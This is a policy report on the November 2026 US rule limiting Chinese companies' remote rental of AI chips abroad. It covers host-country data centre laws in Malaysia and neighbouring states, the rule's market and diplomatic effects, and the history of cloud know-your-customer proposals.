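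Other law firms describe the earlier position as settled. Wiley writes that before the rule, American export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips required a licence. Freshfields wrote much the same in July, before any rule was in force. These firms advise data centres and chip companies, whose interests favour that reading, but it agrees with the text of the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

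BIS has some grounds for reading the old licence requirement more strictly. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and describes the old requirement as covering chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips solely to fill one Chinese customer's lease, one could argue that the chips were "for" that customer even though the customer never owned them. A court might accept this argument more readily for a data centre built to a Chinese company's order than for a cloud provider with hundreds of customers.

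The rule's design makes it hard to argue that remote use was generally illegal before it took effect. BIS gave existing services 90 days to get a licence and threatened the rest with future restrictions, which would be strange if the conduct had been unlawful since 2023. In its press release, BIS also wrote of "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on shipments, which implies that the two had differed.

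The government's case is stronger where the deal went beyond an ordinary rental. An exporter who shipped chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary between May 2025 and May 2026 supplied a restricted buyer, and BIS maintains that the licence requirement never lapsed. Providers had also had a specific warning since May 2025 about customers they knew were training models for military intelligence. The law firms' reading is more convincing for the typical lease, in which a non-Chinese company lawfully bought the chips and a Chinese developer used them for a commercial model.

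## What do Malaysia and the other host countries require?

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia regulate data centres mainly for their use of power and water and, in Singapore's case, for their reliability. As of early December 2026, none of the four appears to have a law requiring data centres to report who uses their AI chips remotely. Malaysia has done the most. It requires a permit to move chips out of the country and plans to record how many come in. Both measures concern the physical movement of chips, so neither applies when a customer uses them remotely.

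### Moving chips out of Malaysia

Malaysia began to tighten its rules under American pressure over smuggling. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Lim's *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (2025). He and the digital minister formed a task force on data centre regulation. Baker McKenzie (2025) reported that the federal Data Centre Task Force, apparently the same body, met that July, and that the government announced a new Data Centre Framework, due to take effect in October. The task force now assesses each project's water and electricity needs before state authorities decide on it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Dai Bieu Nhan Dan. A project may have no tenants to check at that stage.

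In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry was looking into the report about the four engineers with their hard drives. According to Fortune, the ministry said then that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions". It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, but renting computing power generally did not breach even the American controls.

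On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, needed a permit and had to notify the ministry 30 days ahead (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The legal basis is a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list.

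MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 per chip, less than a third of an H100's. Applicants must state the end user, the purpose, the carrier and the final destination, and attach an American re-export licence if one applies. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

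Lawyers disagree with the ministry about how much the permit covers. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out that, on a plain reading of the Act, an exporter has to give notice only if it knows or suspects that the chips may be used for weapons of mass destruction. That would exclude most chips bound for commercial AI developers. The ministry's guideline instructs exporters to submit the form for any chip above the threshold. A court might prefer the narrower reading, because a guideline normally cannot widen the Act it explains.

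On either reading, the permit requirement probably does not cover remote use. In W.Media's *Malaysia's chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* (2025), the law firm Wong & Partners says that the directive does not explicitly regulate imports or chips already installed in Malaysian data centres. The firm thought that sending a chip's technology abroad, for example through cloud services, could attract scrutiny. But an ordinary cloud customer receives none of that technology. The guideline mentions know-your-customer (KYC) checks only as a "tip" for exporters.

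### Identifying the tenants

Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported in mid-November that Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. Nvidia's contracts are stricter than Malaysian law because they cap Chinese business and require cloud partners to provide some information about their customers.

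The government had few legal tools to use in the case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said that if the company bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

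Johari was considering a new law that would require applicants to disclose who operates a planned data centre, where it is and how many AI chips it will bring in. The government also wants operators to report their power consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips but uses enough electricity for only 5,000, some may have left the country. Tom's Hardware notes that the power a chip draws varies in practice and that the plan lacks physical audits. A more basic limitation is that power reports cannot reveal remote use by foreign customers, because a chip in Johor draws the same power whether its user is in Beijing or Kuala Lumpur.

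If Sudland had Malaysia's present laws, Alder could train its model there without the Sudland government learning Alder's name. The chips would stay where they were, so nobody would need an export permit, and officials would have no register of tenants to share with Norland.

Malaysia's first official measure about particular tenants came on 24 November, after the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List. Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). The US blacklisting changed Malaysia's position, since 12 days earlier it had seen no law to apply. The article also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL,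 a Malaysian conglomerate. If so, YTL would also cut off Alibaba, a remote user, by following the advice. But the advice is not law, and Alibaba itself is not one of the seven.

### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has the most developed rules for data centres and cloud companies. Its proposed Digital Infrastructure Bill would require a licence for any data centre with a critical load of 3 megawatts or more, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*. Three megawatts can power roughly 2,000 H100s, so every data centre able to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days would need a licence. Cloud providers, including those based outside Singapore, would need a separate licence if they earn more than S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. A neocloud that rents a Singaporean cluster only to customers in China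 might therefore not need a cloud licence, though the data centre would still need its own.

Neither licence appears to involve checking what customers do. *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (Lee, 2026) lists duties on cybersecurity, business continuity and incident reporting, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Other binding rules cover energy efficiency and clean power, according to *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules* (Eco-Business). But a licence would give the regulator a direct relationship with every large data centre, and Singapore could later add a duty to identify tenants.

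Singapore has used its criminal law against suspected smuggling. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users in transactions worth about $390 million, Lim reports. The offence requires deceiving the supplier, so a Chinese company that rents openly under its own name does not commit it.

Thailand's new rules cover electricity tariffs, guarantees to the grid and water use, according to Eco-Business' *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI boom strains power grid*. In September 2026 the authorities paused construction and approvals for many projects while they prepared national standards on power, water and the environment. Indonesia does not appear to have any rule aimed at remote use of AI chips either.

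### Responses to the American rule

On 18 November, Malaysia's government told data centre operators to comply with the November rule, which Johari said would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements. It was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing and the position of data centres that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said he had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone.

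Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim appeared to take a firmer position on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted American conditions on American companies but refused to extend them to companies from China or elsewhere. But his examples were about manufacturing. He accepted that chips made in Malaysia by American companies might have to go only to the United States, and rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The remote access rule contains neither condition, so his remarks are weak evidence that Malaysia will resist limits on renting.

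Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule, consulting with companies and American officials, and looking for ways to give Singaporean businesses "trusted access" to the technology, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*. The Thai and Indonesian governments do not appear to have responded publicly by early December.

### What the boom is worth

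Host governments have a lot of money at stake. Johor's contracted data centre capacity has grown about sixfold since the end of 2023, to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Wallstreetcn. In 2021 Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data centre investment, or 0.4% of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion), or 43.9%, as Teoh reports. The boom also shows in the central bank's growth figures, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026).

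Malaysia's government has encouraged AI data centres. Operators that meet efficiency standards can claim tax allowances of 60% to 100% of their qualifying capital spending. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia was limiting new data centres unrelated to AI, but that projects bringing advanced technology and AI were "easily approved", according to W.Media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026).

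Chinese companies matter to the boom as both tenants and owners. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that China and Singapore tied as Malaysia's second-largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with around RM38 billion each, behind the United States with about RM60 billion.

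Banks are exposed too. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion since 2023 in syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together. Garcia Herrero attributes 31% of this to South-East Asian banks, 19% to European banks and 12% to Chinese ones. The Chinese share, about $5.8 billion, understates Chinese banks' exposure, because fifteen of them also pledged $18.9 billion towards a separate loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in the region. Garcia Herrero could trace only $3.6 billion of lending by Chinese and South-East Asian banks to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources, and warns that the data are scarce.

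Some of the boom may have been fragile before the November rule. Malaysia's approvals reached RM123.5 billion after nine months, which implies that they fell to about RM28 billion in the third quarter from an average of RM48 billion in the first two. Approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also mentions existing doubts about financing and returns. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports that some operators make only short commitments, which could leave Malaysia unable to recover the cost of power plants and grid connections built for them. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the rule.

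### What a host gains and loses by checking tenants

The United States can punish a host country by making chips harder to get, and the country licence in the November rule already does so. Local cloud companies bear most of the burden, because their American-owned competitors are largely exempt. In July 2025, MITI had warned companies to follow international obligations or risk "secondary sanctions", meaning penalties on businesses that deal with a sanctioned party.

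In the week of 10 November, before the rule appeared, YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed. The loss was 275 times the maximum fine for breaking Malaysia's own chip permit rule. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said, "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

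Until November 2026, a host country that checked tenants strictly would have lost business to countries that did not. A Chinese developer that wanted to avoid Malaysia's checks could have rented similar chips in Thailand, so the total amount of offshore training would not have fallen. The remote access rule weakens this argument against strict checks because its limit on computing power for Chinese companies applies in every foreign country. A large Chinese tenant that leaves Johor will need a provider with an American licence wherever it goes, unless the provider ignores the rule. Malaysia is therefore likely to lose much of the business that strict checks would drive away, even if it does not adopt them.

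A smaller customer, such as a Chinese company renting 200 H100s for an online shop, may be well within the American limit but might still prefer a country that doesn't keep its name on file. With strict checks, Malaysia could also lose some goodwill in Beijing, which has objected to pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

A register of tenants would let a host country answer accusations with evidence. Johari asked the Americans for proof of re-exports, but without its own records Malaysia cannot easily show that the accusations are false. Official records would also help local operators, who now have to investigate who owns their customers before an exporter can safely supply them. But the incentive for governments is weak, because Washington has not publicly promised to drop the country licence for a host that checks its tenants well. Until it does, a government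 can reasonably do as Malaysia has done so far and pass on American demands while leaving the checking to companies.

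## Does closing the cloud route work, and is it wise?

The remote access rule of November 2026 and Nvidia's own restrictions disrupted the rental market within weeks, but it is too early to tell whether Chinese companies will train fewer or weaker models. They will probably train less than they would have otherwise, because every substitute for a large rented cluster is scarcer, slower or more expensive. Whether the rule is wise depends on what the United States gives up to achieve this. The most serious risks are that rented chips end up with smugglers and that China retaliates.

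### What happened in November 2026

Pressure on cloud companies to limit their Chinese business began before the rule. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of 3 November in which five people said Nvidia was requiring cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia's sales staff communicated the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

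Under that cap, a provider with 10,000 H100s in one data centre could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, over six times what the rule now allows without a licence. The cap is stricter than the rule's limit only for a provider with fewer than about 1,550 H100s.

Chinese companies then tried to reserve capacity abroad because they feared that a spying controversy around Nvidia would lead to new American restrictions. *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in foreign chips and that smaller AI labs were considering approaches to providers in South-East Asia. Its three unnamed sources described talks, not signed contracts. The article appeared on 12 November, four days before BIS announced the rule, so a new lease may have been of little use. At a data centre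 over the limit, a lease would be safe until 17 February 2027 at best, long enough for one 90-day training run.

After the rule took effect, some companies went further than it required. According to Stan, CNBC cited two people in reporting that chip sellers were refusing neoclouds with any Chinese customers. The rule allows small rentals, but a seller may find it safer to refuse all such neoclouds than to investigate each customer.

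Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cites a single industry insider as saying that Nvidia was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The claim is plausible because exporters now need a licence to ship to those countries and have to wait for it. But a suspension affects every customer there, Chinese or not, so it is poor evidence about Chinese demand.

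Providers in Asia are meanwhile offering American customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones, according to Ronit Jain, head of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. He would not name the sellers or the buyers. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), he said a B300 cost $7.72 an hour to rent at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. However, the price had started falling in October, before either the rule or the reports of Nvidia's cap, and it was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

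Rental prices would be a poor measure of the rule's success even if the rule worked perfectly. If Chinese companies gave up all the computing they rent abroad, they would free about a million H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of the 9 million that King estimated to be available for commercial rent. Other customers could probably take up much of that capacity without prices collapsing.

Some of those customers could be developers like Alder, which the rule does not restrict. An operator in Johor that has lost a Chinese tenant could offer Alder a large cluster that is already running. The rule may therefore make offshore training slightly easier for developers from other countries.

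The rule has been in effect for only a few weeks, which is too short to judge its effect on training. A 90-day run that started on the day it took effect would end in mid-February, just as existing data centres need their licences. Most models that Chinese companies release this winter will have been trained before the rule could affect them. The first models it could have affected will probably appear in spring or summer 2027, and even then outsiders will not know what the companies would have trained without it.

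### Where the demand could go

A Chinese company gains little by moving a large lease from Johor to Frankfurt, because the rule applies in both places. Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe before the rule. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are under review and that the rule could cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. Some providers may ignore the rule, and Tan cites US Government Accountability Office findings that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. But the Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

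The main exception is the United States itself, since the rule does not appear to cover data centres there. In May, Tan warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. American cloud providers have enough chips, but Chinese companies have reason to fear American surveillance. There appear to be no reports of such a shift yet.

**Smuggled chips.** On 9 November Downing gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for what the headline called a B300 rack. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by 26 November B300 servers were on sale in China for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. The rule may have pushed the price up, but the later figure is the top of a range, and the two prices may not be for the same product.

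The $3.4 million price implies an American price of about $600,000, which is consistent with an eight-chip server. At $7.19 an hour per chip, renting eight B300s costs about $504,000 a year. A black-market buyer therefore pays the equivalent of almost seven years' rent up front, plus electricity. Replacing all the rented computing power would also take more smuggled chips than Epoch AI thinks had entered China by the end of 2025.

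The rule could nevertheless help smugglers by leaving chips without a lawful use. Thousands of B300s went up for sale after it took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the firm GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule, and that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Some of these chips may go to lawful buyers, but an owner with loans to repay and no tenant has a strong reason not to look closely at who is buying.

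The large AI companies are not the only buyers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three likely pathways for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

**Chinese chips.** According to Garcia Herrero, two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below an H100. Replacing a million H100-equivalents would therefore take 2.2 to 4 million Chinese chips. SMIC, which makes them, also has to supply phone and car manufacturers from the same limited capacity. One Chinese technology executive told the Financial Times that domestic suppliers had sold out and that the executive's company was considering weaker chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

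Beijing has made this shortage worse by refusing to let Chinese companies buy the H200, which the United States had cleared for sale to selected customers. Beijing could allow the purchases if losing foreign rentals does enough harm. But Yicai Global's insider expects it to keep building with Chinese servers in 2027, even if that means slower progress and lower returns.

A Chinese company can still train a useful model within the limit by making it smaller or more efficient. DeepSeek reported that V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The 758 H100s that a data centre may rent out without a licence could do that in a little over four months. V3 was impressive for its time, but a 10^26 FLOP run is thirty times larger. Distillation, which Kratsios accused Moonshot of, is another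 way to save computing power. Any move towards efficiency is hard to attribute to the rule, because every developer wants cheaper training anyway.

The table includes several of the early signs that Garcia Herrero suggests watching.

| Where demand goes | What would show it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries or American clouds | US licence approvals for Chinese tenants; large new leases outside South-East Asia | Most leases are private, and some serve local users |
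| Smuggled chips | Black-market prices; gaps between Malaysian and Chinese customs records | Unwanted rental chips could lower prices while smuggling grows |
| Chinese chips | Deliveries by Huawei and Cambricon; Malaysia's imports of Chinese servers | Beijing was promoting domestic chips before the rule |
| Smaller models | Parameters and training data of new Chinese models | Companies often keep these secret, and efficiency improves anyway |

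Nvidia may see a shift before any government does, because it reportedly now demands customer lists from neoclouds before it allocates chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relaying a report in The Information).

### Is a rented chip as good as one in China?

The case for restricting rentals starts with the argument that if the United States will not sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company could do with it, it makes little sense to let the company do the same thing over a network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipments. Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the House bill, called remote access the "weakest link". Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans (McCormick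 and Cotton) and two Democrats (Wyden and Coons) as backers of the Senate version.

For training, the argument is largely right, because the customer gets the same computation and takes the same weights home. Tan notes that physical possession still matters for some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, but not for training frontier models or analysing intelligence. Published estimates put rented chips at between a quarter and a third of China's computing power, which is a large gap in the controls. But most of that computing power is probably not used for training, so it is less clear how much of China's AI progress depends on it.

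One objection is that individual renters are too small to matter. Tan says the around 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train one. The second claim seems wrong. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the chips match about 5,750 H100s, which could complete roughly 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. That is nearly a fifth of a 10^26 run and more than five times what DeepSeek V3 needed. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was far larger. The objection works better for customers with a few hundred chips, and most of them already fall outside the rule.

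The rule also fits poorly with American policy on chip sales. A provider in Johor needs a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company, although the American government has been willing to let some Chinese companies own H200s. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the H200 sales for increasing China's supply of high-end chips and making enforcement harder. But anyone who thinks those sales are safe should think renting is safer, since the chips stay outside China. The argument for the rule is therefore much stronger for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies may not buy, than for H200s.

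### A view of Chinese work, and a switch to stop it

For Washington, renting chips to Chinese developers has one advantage over selling them, because someone else keeps the chips. In theory, American officials could monitor how the developers use them and cut off access in a crisis.

The monitoring part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. The providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, though they have the technical ability. But most of the known rentals were from non-American operators in South-East Asia, where that power is less useful. The public record does not suggest that officials have a clear view of the practice either. They started mapping it only in August 2026, and Kratsios could say only that Moonshot had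 "likely" used its Thai chips for training. The government may have better secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot assume that it does.

If the intelligence is valuable, it would make sense to restrict foreign clouds and leave American ones open. The November rule comes close to doing this, whether or not anyone intended it. Tan nevertheless favours closing both routes together, to prevent a shift to American clouds. Both positions are reasonable. The choice depends on whether American agencies would learn enough from a training run to justify helping it, and nobody outside those agencies has the evidence to judge.

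The response to the rule is good evidence that leaving the chips abroad had preserved American control over them. Within days, Moonshot had dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia, and sellers were refusing to equip neoclouds with Chinese tenants. Smuggled servers already in Shenzhen would have kept running.

Cutting off cloud access is a limited control because it affects only future work. It does not remove weights that a company has already copied home, and if the company publishes them, as Moonshot does, nobody can withdraw them. The longer Washington waits for the right moment to cut off access, the more models will already be finished and out of its reach.

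Critics reply that Washington can cut off cloud access only once and should wait until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Tan warns that acting now could give up future leverage for small gains and encourage Beijing to make its own chips faster. "Only once" is somewhat too strong, since BIS can grant licences case by case and revoke them. But Chinese companies will now plan for the next cut-off, and fewer will depend on foreign clusters for anything important, so the United States has lost some leverage even if it repeals the rule tomorrow.

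Supporters argue instead that closing the cloud route increases American leverage. While Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad, an American offer to sell them slightly worse ones was not worth much. Without rentals, Tan suggests, export licences become a stronger bargaining tool. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits this account, because Chinese companies could still rent better chips at the time. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Beijing wants independence from American chips almost regardless of the consequences. If Beijing starts approving H200 purchases in 2027, the supporters' explanation will look more plausible.

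### Revenue, allies and retaliation

Nvidia argues that access to American computing keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. BIS shares the general aim, saying in *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) that it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate purposes. The dispute is whether renting to Chinese AI companies serves that aim. Supporters of restrictions say it mainly helps competitors of American developers catch up sooner and at lower cost.

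So far the commercial cost to the United States looks small. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chips remain well above last year's, so Nvidia can probably sell its chips to other buyers, and American companies may get capacity in Asia cheaply. The losses fall mainly on Asian operators and their lenders. Yicai Global describes one company, with many Chinese clients at its Malaysian data centre, whose lenders delayed a loan extension while they carried out checks.

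The longer-term risk is that those operators turn to Chinese chips. By July 2026, Nvidia had removed more than half of its Asian buyers from its approved list. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* argues that this sends business to suppliers with fewer compliance demands, which are increasingly Chinese. Chen Jingwei, a data centre expert quoted by Yicai Global, expects some operators in the region to consider Chinese chips but says the chips need time to mature. Chinese suppliers are unlikely to take over the Malaysian market as long as they cannot meet demand at home, but the risk will be more serious in a few years if their output grows.

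Industry critics also worry about effects inside the United States. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* judged that an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act would probably restrict adversaries' ability to develop military and AI technology, but would also limit American innovation. That bill covered remote access more generally. The November rule is narrower, so an American start-up that rents chips in Singapore faces little more than paperwork and delay. The criticism is a better reason to narrow the House bill than to oppose the rule.

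Tan expected a dispute with host countries, which would lose revenue and have to accept American authority over buildings in their own territory. In the first weeks, their governments mostly complied or asked for clarification. That may change if many projects fail or if Washington carries out its threat to penalise governments it considers too lenient.

China's response could do much more harm. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, partly in response to American tariffs. The two governments then suspended their measures under a truce. According to Tan, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend. A serious interruption in supply could easily harm the United States more than delaying a few Chinese models would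 help it.

Supporters can fairly reply that a government that gives in to every such threat cannot have export controls, and that the United States kept its ban on selling the best chips through earlier disputes. But this doesn't make the threat less credible. Stan reported that by late November China had threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule. The truce ends on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before existing data centres need their licences, so the two governments may bargain over the rule before it takes full effect.

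## What must cloud providers find out about their customers?

A limit on renting chips to Chinese companies can only work if providers know which of their customers are Chinese. As of early December 2026, no general American law appears to require cloud providers to identify their customers. Existing duties come from export rules, so they mostly apply to providers that hold advanced American chips or want to buy them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule that would also have required American providers to report large training runs by foreigners, but it never took effect.

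### A duty borrowed from banks

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties began in banking. Criminals need bank accounts to move money, so governments made banks find out whose money they hold. Suppose a company called Heron Trading wants to open an account. The bank checks its name and address against official records. It asks who really owns and controls Heron, because the director who signs the form may be acting for somebody else. It also judges how risky the account is, so a shell company that expects large foreign transfers gets more questions than a bakery. The bank keeps this information for years and reports any suspicious payments to the authorities.

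Cloud providers sell to customers they don't know, some of whom act through other companies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented its 2024 proposal, it noted that other industries already had similar duties. Access Partnership's *US DOC Issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI for IaaS Providers* compares the plan to the rules against money laundering. The comparison is weakest at the reporting stage. Banks can spot suspicious payments because they see the amount and recipient of each one, but a cloud provider can usually see only how much computing a customer uses, not what the customer is computing.

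The US government first planned to extend know-your-customer (KYC) rules to the cloud because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Egan and Heim (2023) applied the idea to AI development in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that providers check any customer renting enough computing power to develop a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Customers below a compute threshold would be exempt, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim thought this could be more precise than controlling chip sales,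 because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that providers not only keep records but also protect customers' models against theft, verify some of what customers tell regulators about their work, and withdraw service from customers that break the rules.

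### The American proposal of 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added AI training to the plan in the 2021 order, and in January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out both orders. The rule would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means of payment and the IP addresses it connected from, and then to verify the identity of foreign customers. If the customer was a company, providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it.

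Providers could have designed their own procedures, with closer checks where the risk was higher, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. They would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Each year, they would have certified to the Commerce Department that their procedures were up to date and reported how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

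Whenever a foreigner used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would also have had to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. BIS asked for comments on what else the report should contain.

BIS had not yet decided how large a model had to be to trigger reporting. The October order provisionally covered runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. The 32,500 H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days have a combined 8-bit peak of about 6.4 × 10^19, which is below that threshold, so a provider could have hosted such a run without having to report it. BIS planned to publish its own technical conditions later and to update them as the technology changed.

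The proposal would also have missed most of the Chinese leases described in press reports. It covered American providers and foreign resellers of their services, but BIS explicitly excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries. A Singaporean company renting out its own servers in Johor would have had no duties under the rule.

BIS received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some commenters warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. ITIF, a think tank that supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers, predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive.

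*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended going ahead with only the identity checks for now. It pointed out that BIS would need a way to determine whether a model had the potential capabilities in question before it could require reports on dangerous models. This was sensible advice, because a provider can reasonably be expected to find out who its customer is but can hardly predict what an unfinished model will be able to do.

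### What became of the two orders and the proposal

President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on 20 January 2025, but the 2021 order apparently still stands. In March 2026, a presidential notice extended the national emergency on which both orders relied (Federal Register, 2026). The notice records the revocation of the October 2023 order but mentions none for the 2021 order, which it also lists.

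The proposed rule has stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it in 2025 as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Commerce Department could still use the 2021 order to require identity checks, but it would probably need a new order or law to require reports of training runs.

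In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to ask them whether they intended to train one. The governor vetoed the bill.

### The duties now in force

The most detailed customer checks in American law apply to chips that go to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, an exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and confirm that no military user or company on the American blacklist will get remote access to the chips.

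If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is. There is no minimum size. A Chinese cloud company's customers are mostly Chinese, so it would have to give an American agency, through the exporter, a nearly complete customer list for those chips. Beijing has its own reasons for refusing H200 purchases, but this condition probably also made the chips less attractive.

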